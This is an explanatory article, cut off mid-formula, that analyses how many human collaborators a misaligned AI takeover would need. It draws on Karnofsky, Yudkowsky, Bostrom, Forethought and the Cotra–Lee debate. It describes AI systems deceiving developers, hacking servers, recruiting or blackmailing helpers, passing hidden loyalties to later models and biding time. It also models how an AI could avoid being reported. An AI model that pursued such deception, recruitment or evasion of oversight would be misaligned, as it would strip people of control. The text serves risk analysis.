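# How many human collaborators a misaligned AI takeover would require

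## What counts as a takeover and what counts as a collaborator

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems hold decisive power and people can no longer correct or remove them. Debate about it usually concerns whether AI systems could develop goals that conflict with human ones, and whether they would be capable enough to act on those goals. The role of people gets less attention. A program on a server cannot sign a lease or carry a box, so in most accounts of a takeover, humans do some of the work. The number of people involved varies by a factor of millions between accounts.

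In the scenario at the low end, a single stranger runs an errand for an AI, which then needs no more human help. Other scenarios involve a workforce that rents buildings, moves money and assembles robots. In others, companies and governments gradually hand over decisions to AI, and the population does not resist. Authors often don't state how many collaborators a takeover would need, although that number largely determines how much an AI's persuasive skill matters. An AI that needs any one helper out of several billion people may find one without being especially persuasive, but it cannot count on that if it needs a particular general or most of an electorate.

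### Takeover and extinction

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, instead call a goal misaligned to the extent that it conflicts with widespread human preferences about AI behaviour, such as honesty and harmlessness. The two definitions give different answers when a person uses an obedient AI to seize power, because the AI does what its user intended but violates widespread preferences. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, lists that case separately as "human takeover" and reserves "AI takeover" for systems that are misaligned and able to overpower humanity. This distinction affects the count because a dictator is a collaborator if an AI has tricked or bribed him, but not if he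 planned the takeover and commands the AI.

Takeover also includes outcomes in which humans survive. In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, the blogger Holden Karnofsky uses "defeat" for any outcome in which AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, includes risks whose moral weight is "comparable to or greater than human extinction", which allows for futures in which people survive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), compares humanity's position in such a future to that of gorillas, which still exist but whose fate depends more on humans than on themselves. A university seminar's map of the book's argument, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, treats the machine's ability to bring all resources under its control, "including humans", as a premise, and extinction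 as a conclusion that requires further premises about the machine's goals.

The number of people an AI takeover requires depends on whether humanity permanently loses control or goes extinct. An AI that rules a living population needs people to keep obeying, or enough guards and machines to force them to. Millions of people would contribute to that outcome in some way, even if they only went to work. An AI that kills everyone doesn't need continued obedience and might need very few helpers, but it would lose every technician, miner and driver at once. A low estimate of the collaborators needed for extinction therefore rests on the large assumption that the AI already has robots that can keep its power stations and chip factories running.

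### Who counts as a collaborator

A collaborator is anyone whose action or deliberate inaction a takeover plan depends on. This includes a guard who unlocks a door and one who sees it open and keeps quiet. It excludes people who do nothing for the plan and never learn that anything is happening. The required number, *k*, is how many collaborators a given scenario needs to succeed. It counts roles rather than particular people. If one courier refuses a parcel, another will usually take it, but a company has only one chief executive at a time.

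Collaborators differ in what they know. A knowing ally understands that they are helping an AI gain power, while an unwitting worker does a task without knowing its purpose. Ngo and colleagues mention a small real case of an AI seeking unwitting help. An early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, told a human that it had a visual impairment and needed help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs.

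Collaborators also differ in position. An insider is a collaborator whose job gives authority or access that outsiders lack, such as a payroll clerk who can approve a transfer. An insider can be a knowing ally or an unwitting worker, since the clerk may be in on a fraud or may have believed a forged invoice. Because these categories overlap, a careful count includes each person only once.

Acquiescence is the least demanding role, since it means going along with a change of power without actively supporting it. A takeover can depend on millions of people acquiescing without depending on any particular one of them. This makes the number needed hard to state, and a count of collaborators can easily omit it.

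### One scenario, several totals

In his essay, Karnofsky sets aside superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people, and supposes there are very large numbers of AI systems with roughly human ability. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, equal to roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. These AIs would have plenty of minds but would lack a place where nobody could switch them off.

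People supply much of what the AI lacks. Cold Takes describes human allies who rent servers and acquire property, so that an "AI headquarters" officially belongs to a human and the authorities have trouble spotting it. Company heads and political leaders cooperate under threat. Workers who are "unwitting, or allied" build robots with hidden back doors. Outsiders who notice something is wrong hesitate to attack, partly because the scale of the danger is unclear.

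Karnofsky does not say how many people play each of these roles. Suppose, for illustration, that three people knowingly rent the property, two executives give in to blackmail without learning who is behind it, 4,000 factory employees unknowingly help by building the robots, and three million people in the surrounding region know about the headquarters and leave it alone. The number of collaborators then depends on which of these groups count.

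| Who counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Knowing allies only | 3 |
| Knowing allies and insiders | 5 |
| The same, plus unwitting workers | 4,005 |
| The same, plus acquiescent citizens | 3,004,005 |

All four totals describe the same events. Someone who doubts that an AI could recruit three million collaborators and someone who thinks it would need only three may agree on every fact and differ only in what they mean by "collaborator". The narrow rule is better for questions about secrecy, because knowing allies could reveal the most, though a factory worker can also grow suspicious. The wide rule is more useful for questions about how a takeover might fail, because a strike at the robot factory could stop the plan as surely as a defection by one of the three knowing allies.

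### Persuasion and percentage points

Persuasion is communication that changes what a person believes or wants, so that they choose to do something they would otherwise have declined. Payment leaves beliefs alone and changes what the person gets for the act. Threats work similarly, by changing what happens if the person refuses. Deception gets a person to agree to one thing and do another, as when a courier agrees to deliver medicine and unknowingly delivers a weapon. These methods can overlap. Karnofsky's list of recruiting methods includes manipulation, deception, blackmail and genuine promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge, which are part argument and part offer. The distinction still matters because evidence about one method does not carry over to the others. An experiment in which a chatbot shifts opinions on tax policy measures persuasion, but it does not estimate how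 many people would do an odd job for a stranger for good pay.

Persuasion experiments often report their effects in percentage points. Researchers randomly assign participants to receive a message or not, then compare the two groups. If 40 per cent of the group without the message agree with a statement and 45 per cent of the group with it do, the effect is 5 percentage points, a relative increase of 12.5 per cent. The message has produced a net gain of five supporters for every hundred people who received it.

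Some experiments ask people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 and report the average change. A five-point shift can mean that everyone moved slightly and nobody changed sides. The starting level also matters. A rise from 40 to 45 per cent increases the number of willing people by an eighth, while a rise from 0.1 to 5.1 per cent multiplies it by 51, though both are effects of 5 percentage points. Recruitment depends on the conversion rate, the probability that a person the AI approaches agrees to help. That rate presumably starts near zero when people are asked to knowingly help an AI gain power. Experiments on ordinary political questions, where many people already lean each way, are weak evidence about how far it could rise.

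### The single helper

The low extreme goes back to a 2008 book chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, titled *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is much more intelligent than people and thinks far faster. It has worked out how to build a powerful manufacturing technology but has no means of acting in the physical world. So it finds one person with an internet connection and pays, blackmails or fools them into doing a small physical job. After that it has its own machinery and no longer needs people. Yudkowsky suggests that this might take about a week from the decisive scientific advance. He presents it as just one path he thought of, and adds that a smarter mind might find a better one, or switch to another if the first were blocked.

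The helper in this story need not be important, sympathetic or well informed. One helper running a single errand is enough because the AI has the technology to do everything that follows. Without that technology, the AI would need builders, suppliers and somewhere to put them, and the number of helpers would rise quickly. Even the figure of one depends on a narrow way of counting, because the wider definition includes the staff of ordinary firms that fill the AI's orders and the couriers who carry the parcels as unwitting workers.

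Yudkowsky's scenario does not require extraordinary persuasion either. Human criminals can use bribery, blackmail and cover stories, and an AI that can approach many people needs only one of them to agree, provided none of the others raises the alarm first. Yudkowsky did think extraordinary persuasion was possible. In a draft of the chapter (2006), he complained that the word "intelligence" makes people picture a machine that is very good at chess or mathematics but not "superhumanly persuasive".

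In the same chapter, Yudkowsky sorts human strategies for reducing risk by how much cooperation they need. Local strategies need only a small group, majoritarian ones need most people to go along, and unanimous ones fail if anybody defects. He considers it vastly easier to raise a hundred million dollars for a local project than to achieve global political change. He does not apply the scheme to an AI's own plans, but the reasoning carries over easily, because a plan that needs a person to run one errand has far fewer ways to fail through human refusal than a plan that needs a movement.

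### Social manipulation as one route among several

Bostrom treated influence over people more explicitly. The sixth chapter of his book names six "superpowers" that would be useful to an AI seeking control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists them as intelligence amplification (an AI improving its own intelligence), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. According to the guide, an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, get support and encourage the courses of action it wants. These uses involve different collaborators. Escape might take one insider with the right access, while support implies allies. An AI that steers a government or the public towards some course of action may rely on large numbers of people who don't know they are helping it.

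The abilities can also substitute for one another. An AI that is very good at AI research might build the social skills it lacks, and one that can hack can steal money to hire people. In a comment below *Superintelligence 8*, one participant suggested that extreme social manipulation could get human AI researchers to help a system improve itself, and that large funds combined with merely human social skill would probably achieve the same. If that is right, an AI's persuasive ability does not by itself determine how many collaborators it needs. Better technology can lower the number, and the AI can hire people it cannot persuade.

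Ngo and colleagues contrast scenarios like Yudkowsky's, in which a few AIs rapidly invent overwhelming technology, with the more gradual loss of control that many other alignment researchers fear. The gradual version involves "millions or billions" of AI copies across society, but its human collaborators are harder to count. In their sketch, AI assistants emotionally manipulate their users and feed them biased information, and the users delegate more and more important decisions until the assistants are in effect running large corporations. Many of those users would be unwitting workers and some would be insiders, but nobody would need to ask them whether they want to help an AI take power.

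## What an AI would still need people for

One way to estimate how many collaborators a takeover needs is to list the work it involves and subtract whatever machines could do. Most accounts include five kinds of work: getting access to protected systems and decisions, carrying out physical tasks, supplying armed force, keeping power stations and computers running, and keeping the public's consent. The number of people needed for each kind is roughly the number who do it now, multiplied by the share of the work that the plan depends on and the share that machines cannot do. Suppose 400,000 people run a country's electricity system. An AI that needs a tenth of the system, and can automate nine-tenths of the labour in that part, still needs 400,000 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 4,000 people.

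The required number, *k*, is the sum of the five results if nobody is counted twice. Employment statistics give the number of current workers for some of these jobs. The two shares are guesses, and they account for most of the disagreement about *k*.

### Access to systems and decisions

Executives, system administrators and officials currently decide who may enter a server room, release software or move a large sum of money. There are no statistics on how many there are, but at the companies that build advanced AI the group is fairly small. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures AI capabilities, writes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that thousands of people work on advancing AI today. A takeover plan would depend only on the few of them who control a particular system.

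An AI might not need any human collaborators. In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky imagines AIs that find security holes in the servers of the company running them. They appear to managers to be working on profitable projects while they use the servers for their own purposes. He also points out that an AI could pose as a customer to rent servers, sign the contract digitally and pay by bank transfer or in cryptocurrency. That would remove one of the jobs he gives to human allies elsewhere in the essay.

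Ordinary delegation could have a similar effect. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, argues that AI companies could replace their human developers with AI systems, perhaps leaving only senior leaders with access to the most capable models. An AI that does the development work already has much of the access that an insider would otherwise have to provide, and fewer employees would be left to notice a problem. So an AI might need anywhere from zero to a handful of people for access, though each of them may be hard to replace.

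### Physical tasks

Karnofsky puts the world's working-age population at about five billion, so an AI with money to spend would have plenty of candidates for simple errands. How many people it needs depends on whether the work is one-off or ongoing. One person could collect a parcel or plug in a server in an afternoon, but replacing parts as they fail would require a permanent workforce.

Robots are one possible substitute for people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee agree that manufacturers already make thousands of humanoid robots, though Cotra adds that they are not yet very useful. Price may be a smaller obstacle than skill. Forethought cites a rough estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to own and run, and that this could fall below $1 once factories produce them at scale.

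An AI could also use less skilled people. Cotra describes labourers who wear cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do. This arrangement takes as many people as before, but they don't need to already know how to service an electrical transformer, for example. The AI can therefore choose from a much larger group and easily replace anyone who refuses.

### Armed force

Soldiers and police officers supply armed force today. Judging from a comparison in Karnofsky's essay, the United States has fewer than three million active and reserve military personnel, and seizing power takes only a fraction of an army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions (several hundred to a thousand soldiers each) when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The remaining soldiers still count as collaborators under the wide definition, because the plan depends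 on them staying in their barracks.

Forethought's central argument starts from the fact that even dictators rely on other people. They need soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these groups can refuse. In established democracies, soldiers mostly stay loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to do the same, which makes a coup hard to start. Robots and AI systems that obey one person would remove this check. A leader could seize power without persuading any soldiers, break a strike by giving the strikers' jobs to machines, and later replace even the allies who helped with the coup.

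The report concerns human plotters, and only some of its reasoning applies to a misaligned AI. Replacing soldiers with robots would remove a human check in either case, because robots don't need to be persuaded to obey, whoever commands them. The point about hacking also applies, since an AI that could break into enough military systems would not need anyone's allegiance. The researchers also describe a chief executive who orders AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which pass it on until later models run weapons for the army. A misaligned AI that did the same development work could pass on its own goals without a chief executive's involvement.

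An AI would not have a human leader's formal authority. A head of state can openly cite the law to demand military robots that obey the commander-in-chief. It is hard to imagine an official openly approving weapons that answer to an AI, so the AI would have to deceive or control the insider whose orders the robots follow. Forethought's scenario of a rapid, secret military build-up also gives the human plotter a large company or a procurement budget. An AI would need human owners who don't notice what their factories are producing, unless it already controlled the factories. And while a human plotter needs AI systems that follow orders, a misaligned AI needs other AI systems to take its side, which they might not do.

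Forethought raises the possibility that someone could stage a coup using AI systems that only appear obedient, and that those systems could later seize power for themselves. The plotter would unknowingly be a collaborator, supplying the authority that the AI lacks.

### Power, data centres and chips

Upkeep involves far more people than the other kinds of work, except public consent. The American figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (*Employment for Utilities*, the series *All Employees, Semiconductor and Other Electronic Component Manufacturing*, and a 2026 article on power plants). The worldwide figure is from the International Energy Agency (IEA), as reported in the trade publication Power Peak Digest. The company figures come from two Stock Analysis pages, one of them *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TPE:2330)*. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes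 chips for most leading AI companies, and ASML builds the machines that print circuits onto those chips.

| Workforce | People | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US private power plants | 161,100 | December 2025 |
| US electricity generation, transmission and distribution | 420,600 | 2025 |
| US makers of semiconductors and other electronic components | 367,500 | February 2026 |
| TSMC | 83,825 | End of 2024 |
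| ASML | 44,027 | Undated |
| Electricity sector worldwide | 22.6 million | 2024 |

These figures overstate what an AI would need, because most electricity goes to homes, offices and factories that it could do without. They also leave out people it would need, such as the miners, lorry drivers and machine-tool makers who supply the power and chip industries. Even for electricity, the total depends on which jobs are counted. For 2024, the US Department of Energy reported 933,800 people in power generation and 1,463,700 in transmission, distribution and storage, according to Industrial Info's *DOE Quietly Rolls Out Latest Yearly Energy Jobs Report*. The total is nearly six times the Bureau's figure for the same year, partly because the department also counts natural gas networks.

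Automation has reduced this workforce slowly, and recently the workforce has grown. The Bureau's count for American electricity fell from 550,200 in 1990 to 380,600 in 2021, then rose by about a tenth in four years. According to the Department of Energy's *President Trump's Energy Dominance Agenda is Delivering for American Energy Workers* (2026), electric transmission and distribution added 17,900 workers in the latest year. NOTUS's *Energy Jobs Fell in Almost Every Sector Last Year* (2026) reports that the energy industry as a whole lost about 86,000 workers. It also reports that officials attributed growth in the networks partly to the expansion of data centres, so for now building more AI means hiring more people to keep the grid running.

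### What would happen if everyone died today

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replies that an AI that killed everyone at once today would probably doom itself. Power stations would soon lack operators and spare parts. The specialised processors that run AI last about five to seven years, and the supply chain that replaces them is among the most complicated in the world, with only a few key firms at each step. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in engineers' heads.

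A very capable AI might learn to do all this work itself. But AI Impacts argues that it would have to practise before it could be confident of success, and that people would notice an AI manufacturing chips much more easily than one lying about its goals. The AI could instead coerce or persuade the people who already have the skills. It would then need specialists across the world to cooperate, which AI Impacts considers significantly harder than winning over a small group of its choosing. The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals. An AI without them might not care about surviving, but it would also have less reason to seek power.

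A commenter on the post complained that it doesn't try to solve these problems from the AI's side, and so overlooks obvious partial solutions. One is to put off the need for chipmakers. An AI with a stock of working chips and a single power station might run for several years with a few hundred people on site, as long as fuel and parts kept arriving. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates an average of 192 jobs at each American nuclear power establishment. The AI may also not need to practise in secret, because companies have commercial reasons to let AI systems run factories openly. AI Impacts makes a strong case against sudden extinction with present-day infrastructure, but its argument is much weaker against an AI that keeps people alive and working, or that waits.

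### Self-sufficient AI

The AI Impacts argument stops applying once there is what Cotra calls a self-sufficient AI population. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, January 2026) defines this as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, robots and industry behind them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The definition covers deployment as well as ability, so AI systems that could run a power station do not qualify if people still run all the power stations and the AIs could not take over in time. Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

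Cotra thinks AIs would need self-sufficiency to survive the death of every human, but not to take over. The research organisation RAND likewise includes survival without human maintainers among its requirements for an AI to cause extinction. Cotra thinks AIs could take control while still depending on people for important physical work, and could manipulate or coerce those people into building what the AIs lack.

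In Planned Obsolescence she later divided the path to full automation into stages. Today, every major economic sector would produce nothing without people. AI reaches "adequacy" in a sector when it can produce some output without people, however little. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow progress in the sector more than removing the people would, and at "supremacy" output would rise if the people left. An AI population that was only adequate at running its own supply chain could survive without humans but would be far poorer, so it would have a practical reason to keep human workers for some time.

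Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disputed her forecast in Asterisk. He gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of never arriving, with a median estimate of 50 years. Much of his case rests on experience with simpler machines. Six years earlier, he had visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunches. They seemed to work well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company behind them has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere. A humanoid robot is much harder to build, because human hands have dense touch sensors and very fine control, and a human body can work for decades, while a prototype might need repairs after a few days. Lee thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to hundreds of millions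 of cheap, durable robots.

Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their control software than by their hardware. If that is right, better AI would make existing robot designs useful, and production could grow quickly. She also thinks an AI far more intelligent than people might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines based on biology. Lee does not rule this out, but he thinks it could require a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop.

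They also disagreed about tacit knowledge, which is what skilled workers know that isn't in manuals. Lee guessed that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replied that companies would profit from training AI systems on these skills, and that a sufficiently general AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Lee doubted that automating the staff of a chip factory would bring large gains. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out that training for each specialised job would be hard to extend to the thousands of products further up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle those.

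Cotra and Lee debated how many people an AI population would need before it became fully self-sufficient. Cotra asked whether a thousand unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces could keep it going alongside millions of robots. Lee agreed that AI-directed labour could become possible a decade or more before robots replace everyone, but thought it would take tens of millions of people. He argued that if a thousand people were enough, an AI could manage with robots that break down every week and keep replacing them. He added that if a mine in Chile produces something essential, someone has to be there to do the 1 per cent of the work that its machines cannot.

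Lee's point shows why multiplying a workforce by the share of labour that machines cannot do can underestimate how many people an AI would need. Suppose 10,000 mines, power stations and depots employ 100 people each. By this method, automating 99 per cent of the labour would leave 10,000 people, one for each site. But if every site needs somebody present day and night, covering all 168 hours of the week with people who work 40 hours each would take about 42,000 people. An AI could reduce this number by closing sites, redesigning its equipment to use fewer materials or sending repair robots from place to place.

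Cotra and Lee disagree less about the present than about the future. Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people currently sustain the world's AI systems, and Lee did not object. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track that number as it falls, because a few thousand essential workers would be far easier to coerce or recruit than a million.

### Public consent

The public consents to a new ruler mostly by continuing to pay taxes, obey instructions and go to work. The ruler needs enough people to do this. How many is enough cannot be determined from statistics, but it could be most of a country's population. It also depends on what people know, since someone who never learns of a takeover cannot decide to resist it. An AI that rules through a human figurehead could postpone the need for consent, at least while its role stays secret.

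Force and automation could further reduce the number of people needed. Forethought suggests that AI would make surveillance and censorship much cheaper, and that machines could do the work of people who go on strike. Governments that live on oil revenue and don't depend on taxing their citizens tend to be less accountable to them, and Forethought suggests the same might be true of a government that gets its revenue from AI companies.

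An AI's need for public consent therefore overlaps with its need for people to maintain its infrastructure. A strike by electricity workers could stop an AI within days, while a strike by people whose jobs machines can already do would barely affect it. As automation spreads, an AI would need the consent of fewer people.

### Winning by weight of numbers

Karnofsky argues that an AI population could overcome most of these limits without being much cleverer than people. To reach his estimate of several hundred million AI copies, he assumes that training the first AI with human-level ability takes 10^30 basic arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used in training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for one year. That would be over a thousand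 times the staff of Google, and over a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces. The AIs could earn money, rent more computers and multiply into the billions.

With so many skilled workers of their own, the AIs would find human allies useful but not essential. Cold Takes lists recruitment as one way to get property that nobody can shut down. The AIs could also deceive the company whose servers they run on, take over military equipment they already operate, or strike a deal with a government. They could combine these methods or switch if one failed. Karnofsky thinks the total numbers and resources on each side would decide the outcome, so blocking any one route would give people little protection.

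Karnofsky's argument is stronger for work done on computers than for physical work. Hundreds of millions of extra minds could help with hacking, planning and making money, but they could not replace a burnt-out transformer without robots or people to do it. Karnofsky expects companies to routinely put AIs in control of large numbers of robots and weapons. If they do, the AIs would have the equipment they need before the conflict starts. He also assumes that AIs across the world coordinate against humanity. If many of them stayed loyal to their users, the numerical advantage would shrink or disappear.

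### Seizing power and keeping it

An AI can need several orders of magnitude more people to keep power than to seize it. It might seize power with one deceived official and a few battalions, or with no soldiers if robots have replaced them. Immediately afterwards, it would still depend on the millions of people who run the power grid, the mines and the chip factories.

Most of those millions would only need to keep turning up for work, which they might do for wages, out of fear, or because they hadn't noticed a change. The AI could therefore need a very large number of people to keep power without having to do much persuading. But it would be exposed to strikes and sabotage for as long as it needed their labour.

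The longer an AI waits, the fewer people it would need to keep power, mostly because companies automate power stations, chip factories and other work for their own reasons. The forecasts in the Asterisk debate imply very different rates of decline. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 million people sustain AI today. Reaching 1,000 would take a little over 14 halvings. The number would have to halve about every eight months to get there in ten years, or every three and a half years to get there over Lee's 50. Either forecast would require a much faster decline than in the American electricity industry, where employment fell by less than a third in the three decades to 2021. That record partly reflects changes in demand for power, and it is a poor guide to what much better robots could do.

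Waiting could also reduce the number of people an AI needs to seize power, if armies replace soldiers with machines in the meantime. Karnofsky imagines AIs that mostly behave themselves while their numbers and responsibilities grow, much as a discontented population avoids hopeless revolts until it sees a real chance. But while an AI waits, its developers might discover its goals and retrain or replace it. According to the forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an AI that takes one country and then pauses to build robots gives other AIs time to seize countries too. An AI that expects to lose its position soon may have to act while it still needs millions of people.

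## How the required number changes the value of persuasion

A few simple formulas show how the value of persuasion depends on the number of people a plan needs. Each uses the conversion rate, *p*, to calculate the chance that a plan finds enough collaborators. Doubling *p* shows the plan's sensitivity to persuasion, meaning how much its chance of success changes with the conversion rate. The real conversion rate for helping an AI seize power is unknown. All the inputs are invented for illustration, except the leak rates and group sizes taken from published work on conspiracies.

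### Any one of many people

Suppose a plan needs one helper and anybody will do. The AI approaches *n* people, and each agrees with probability *p*, whatever the others do. One person refuses with probability 1 − p, so all of them refuse with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one agrees is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose one person in a thousand would agree to help, so *p* is 0.001. An AI that approaches 20 people has a 2.0 per cent chance of finding a helper, and doubling *p* raises this to 3.9 per cent. If it approaches 1,000 people, doubling *p* raises the chance from 63 to 86 per cent. If it approaches 10,000, the chance is already above 99.99 per cent, so extra persuasiveness changes almost nothing. The gain in percentage points is largest when the chance starts at 50 per cent, which here takes about 693 approaches, and doubling *p* then raises it to 75 per cent.

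Approaching twice as many people has nearly the same effect as doubling *p*. An AI that can easily send many messages can therefore make up for weak persuasion by asking more people. Yudkowsky's single errand-runner fits this case, because any stranger with an internet connection would do. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post, describes a more ambitious version in which an AI backs "a portfolio of human proxies" and helps them take over a nation. Only one proxy has to succeed, but that proxy would need their own followers and officials.

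The post also reports a friend's objection that people adapt to new tricks and society pushes back. In the formula, *p* would then fall as the AI approaches more people. If *p* starts at 0.001 and halves after every 500 people, even an unlimited number of approaches would give only about a 63 per cent chance of finding a helper. Doubling *p* throughout would raise that chance to about 86 per cent. If society does resist in this way, an AI's persuasive skill matters however many people it can reach.

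### Particular people who must all agree

Now suppose the plan needs *k* particular people, such as a certain general and a certain chief executive, and fails if any of them refuses. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is

p^k

Doubling *p*, the probability that each person agrees, multiplies the chance that all *k* people agree by 2^k, which is 32 for five people and about a million for twenty. But the starting chance is usually so small that the plan would still almost certainly fail. If each of five people would agree with probability 0.1, the chance that all five agree is 1 in 100,000, and doubling *p* to 0.2 raises it only to 1 in 3,125. Doubling adds much more when *p* is already high. For five people, going from 0.45 to 0.9 raises the chance from 1.8 to 59 per cent.

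Plans of this kind demand very reliable persuasion. To have an even chance of convincing everyone in a group of five, an AI needs an 87 per cent chance of convincing each person. For a group of twenty, it needs 97 per cent. A human recruiter who convinced nine people out of ten would be extraordinarily good, but would have only a 12 per cent chance of convincing all twenty.

Substitutes make the task much easier. Suppose the plan has five roles to fill and ten suitable candidates for each, and that nobody's refusal affects anyone else. With *p* at 0.2, the chance of filling a single role is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent, and the chance of filling all five is 57 per cent. With one candidate per role, it was 0.03 per cent. Doubling *p* to 0.4 would raise the chance of filling all five roles with ten candidates each from 57 to 97 per cent. Estimating the risk from a small group of insiders therefore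 requires knowing how many people could fill each role, as well as how many roles there are.

### Thousands out of a million

Some plans need a large number of people but no one in particular. Suppose an AI can reach a million people and needs at least 5,000 of them. If *p* is 0.003, it will recruit about 3,000, with a standard deviation of only about 55, so the plan will almost surely fail. If *p* is 0.006, it will recruit about 6,000 and almost surely succeed. Doubling *p* from 0.01 to 0.02 would raise the number of recruits from about 10,000 to 20,000, which makes no difference because 5,000 were enough.

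The plan's chance of success rises from about 8 per cent at 0.0049 to about 92 per cent at 0.0051. If this were realistic, a 4 per cent relative improvement in persuasion could decide the outcome, while a tenfold improvement elsewhere on the scale might do nothing.

The switch is so sharp because the calculation assumes that a million people decide independently, so chance variation averages out. Real people respond to the same news and talk to each other, and past a social tipping point they may join mainly because others have. One person's answer is therefore evidence about everyone else's. *Madness of the crowd*, a paper on mass behaviour, models the spread of conspiracy beliefs similarly to that of an infectious disease. People pick up the belief from contact with believers and may drop it after contact with non-believers.

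Suppose, for example, that the public mood is equally likely to be hostile, neutral or receptive. Suppose also that the conversion rate is a third as high in a hostile mood as in a neutral one, and three times as high in a receptive mood as in a neutral one. Everyone shares the same mood, so approaching more people doesn't average out its effect.

| Neutral conversion rate | Chance of 5,000 recruits, independent responses | Chance with a shared mood |
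|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | Almost 0% | 33% |
| 0.006 | Almost 100% | 67% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | 67% |
| 0.02 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The plan with *p* = 0.003 might now succeed, because the public mood might be receptive. At 0.01 it can still fail, because the mood might be hostile, so doubling *p* to 0.02 becomes worthwhile. Since nobody knows the mood in advance, the forecast chance of success should rise gradually with *p* even if the true threshold is sharp.

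Correlation also affects the smaller plans. In the extreme case where everyone gives the same answer, the chance of success is *p*, however many people the AI asks or needs. That would cut the chance of recruiting at least one helper from a thousand strangers from 63 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and raise the chance of recruiting all of five officials, each with a 0.1 probability of agreeing, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

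### When one report ends the plan

So far, a refusal has cost the AI nothing. But a person who refuses might also call the police or the company that runs the AI. Let each approach end in agreement with probability *p*, in a report with probability *r*, or in neither, and suppose that a single report ends the plan. People who refuse and keep quiet don't affect the result, as long as there are others to ask. Of the approaches that do affect it, a fraction p/(p + r) are agreements. An AI that needs *k* people needs *k* of these in a row, so its chance of success is

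(p/(p + r))^k

If agreement and reporting are equally likely, the chance is 50 per cent for one collaborator and 3 per cent for five. Doubling *p* raises these to 67 and 13 per cent. The chance depends only on the ratio of *p* to *r*, so an AI that convinces one person in ten and is reported by one in ten has the same chance as an AI that convinces one in a thousand and is reported by one in a thousand, though the second has to contact far more people.

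The risk of being reported removes most of the advantage of approaching many strangers. In the example with 10,000 people and a conversion rate of 0.001, success was almost certain. If each approach also has a 1 per cent chance of ending in a report, reports are ten times as likely as agreements, and the chance of getting a helper before a report is only 9 per cent. Doubling the conversion rate raises that chance to 17 per cent, whereas it would have made almost no difference without the risk of a report.

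Recruiting 1,000 knowing allies under these conditions would be extremely hard. If *p* equals *r*, the chance of success is about 1 in 10³⁰¹. For an even chance, the AI would need about 1,442 agreements for every report. A ratio of 100 to 1 would already be remarkable for a request to help overthrow human control, but it gives only a 0.005 per cent chance. Doubling *p* from there raises the chance to only 0.7 per cent.

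When reports are rare compared with agreements, the formula is close to e^(−kr/p), where e is about 2.718. Doubling *p*, halving *r* or halving *k* then has about the same effect. An AI could therefore gain as much from avoiding people likely to report it as from making better arguments. It might start with a harmless request and reveal more only to people who respond well, or look for people with their own reasons to avoid the authorities. Human recruiters for criminal and extremist groups can do the same, so a low report rate does not require superhuman skill.

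### Keeping the secret afterwards

The recruitment formula stops when the last person agrees, but the allies must then stay quiet until the plan succeeds. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a model of this for human conspiracies, in order to test claims such as the idea that NASA faked the Moon landings. Suppose *N* people know the secret and each has a probability *q* of leaking it in a given year. (Grimes calls this probability *p*, which would clash with the conversion rate.) The probability that at least one of them leaks it in a year is 1 − (1 − q)^N. Grimes treats this as the average number of leaks per year and assumes that leaks occur independently, like calls arriving at a switchboard. The chance that the secret has come out after *t* years is then

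L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − q)^N))

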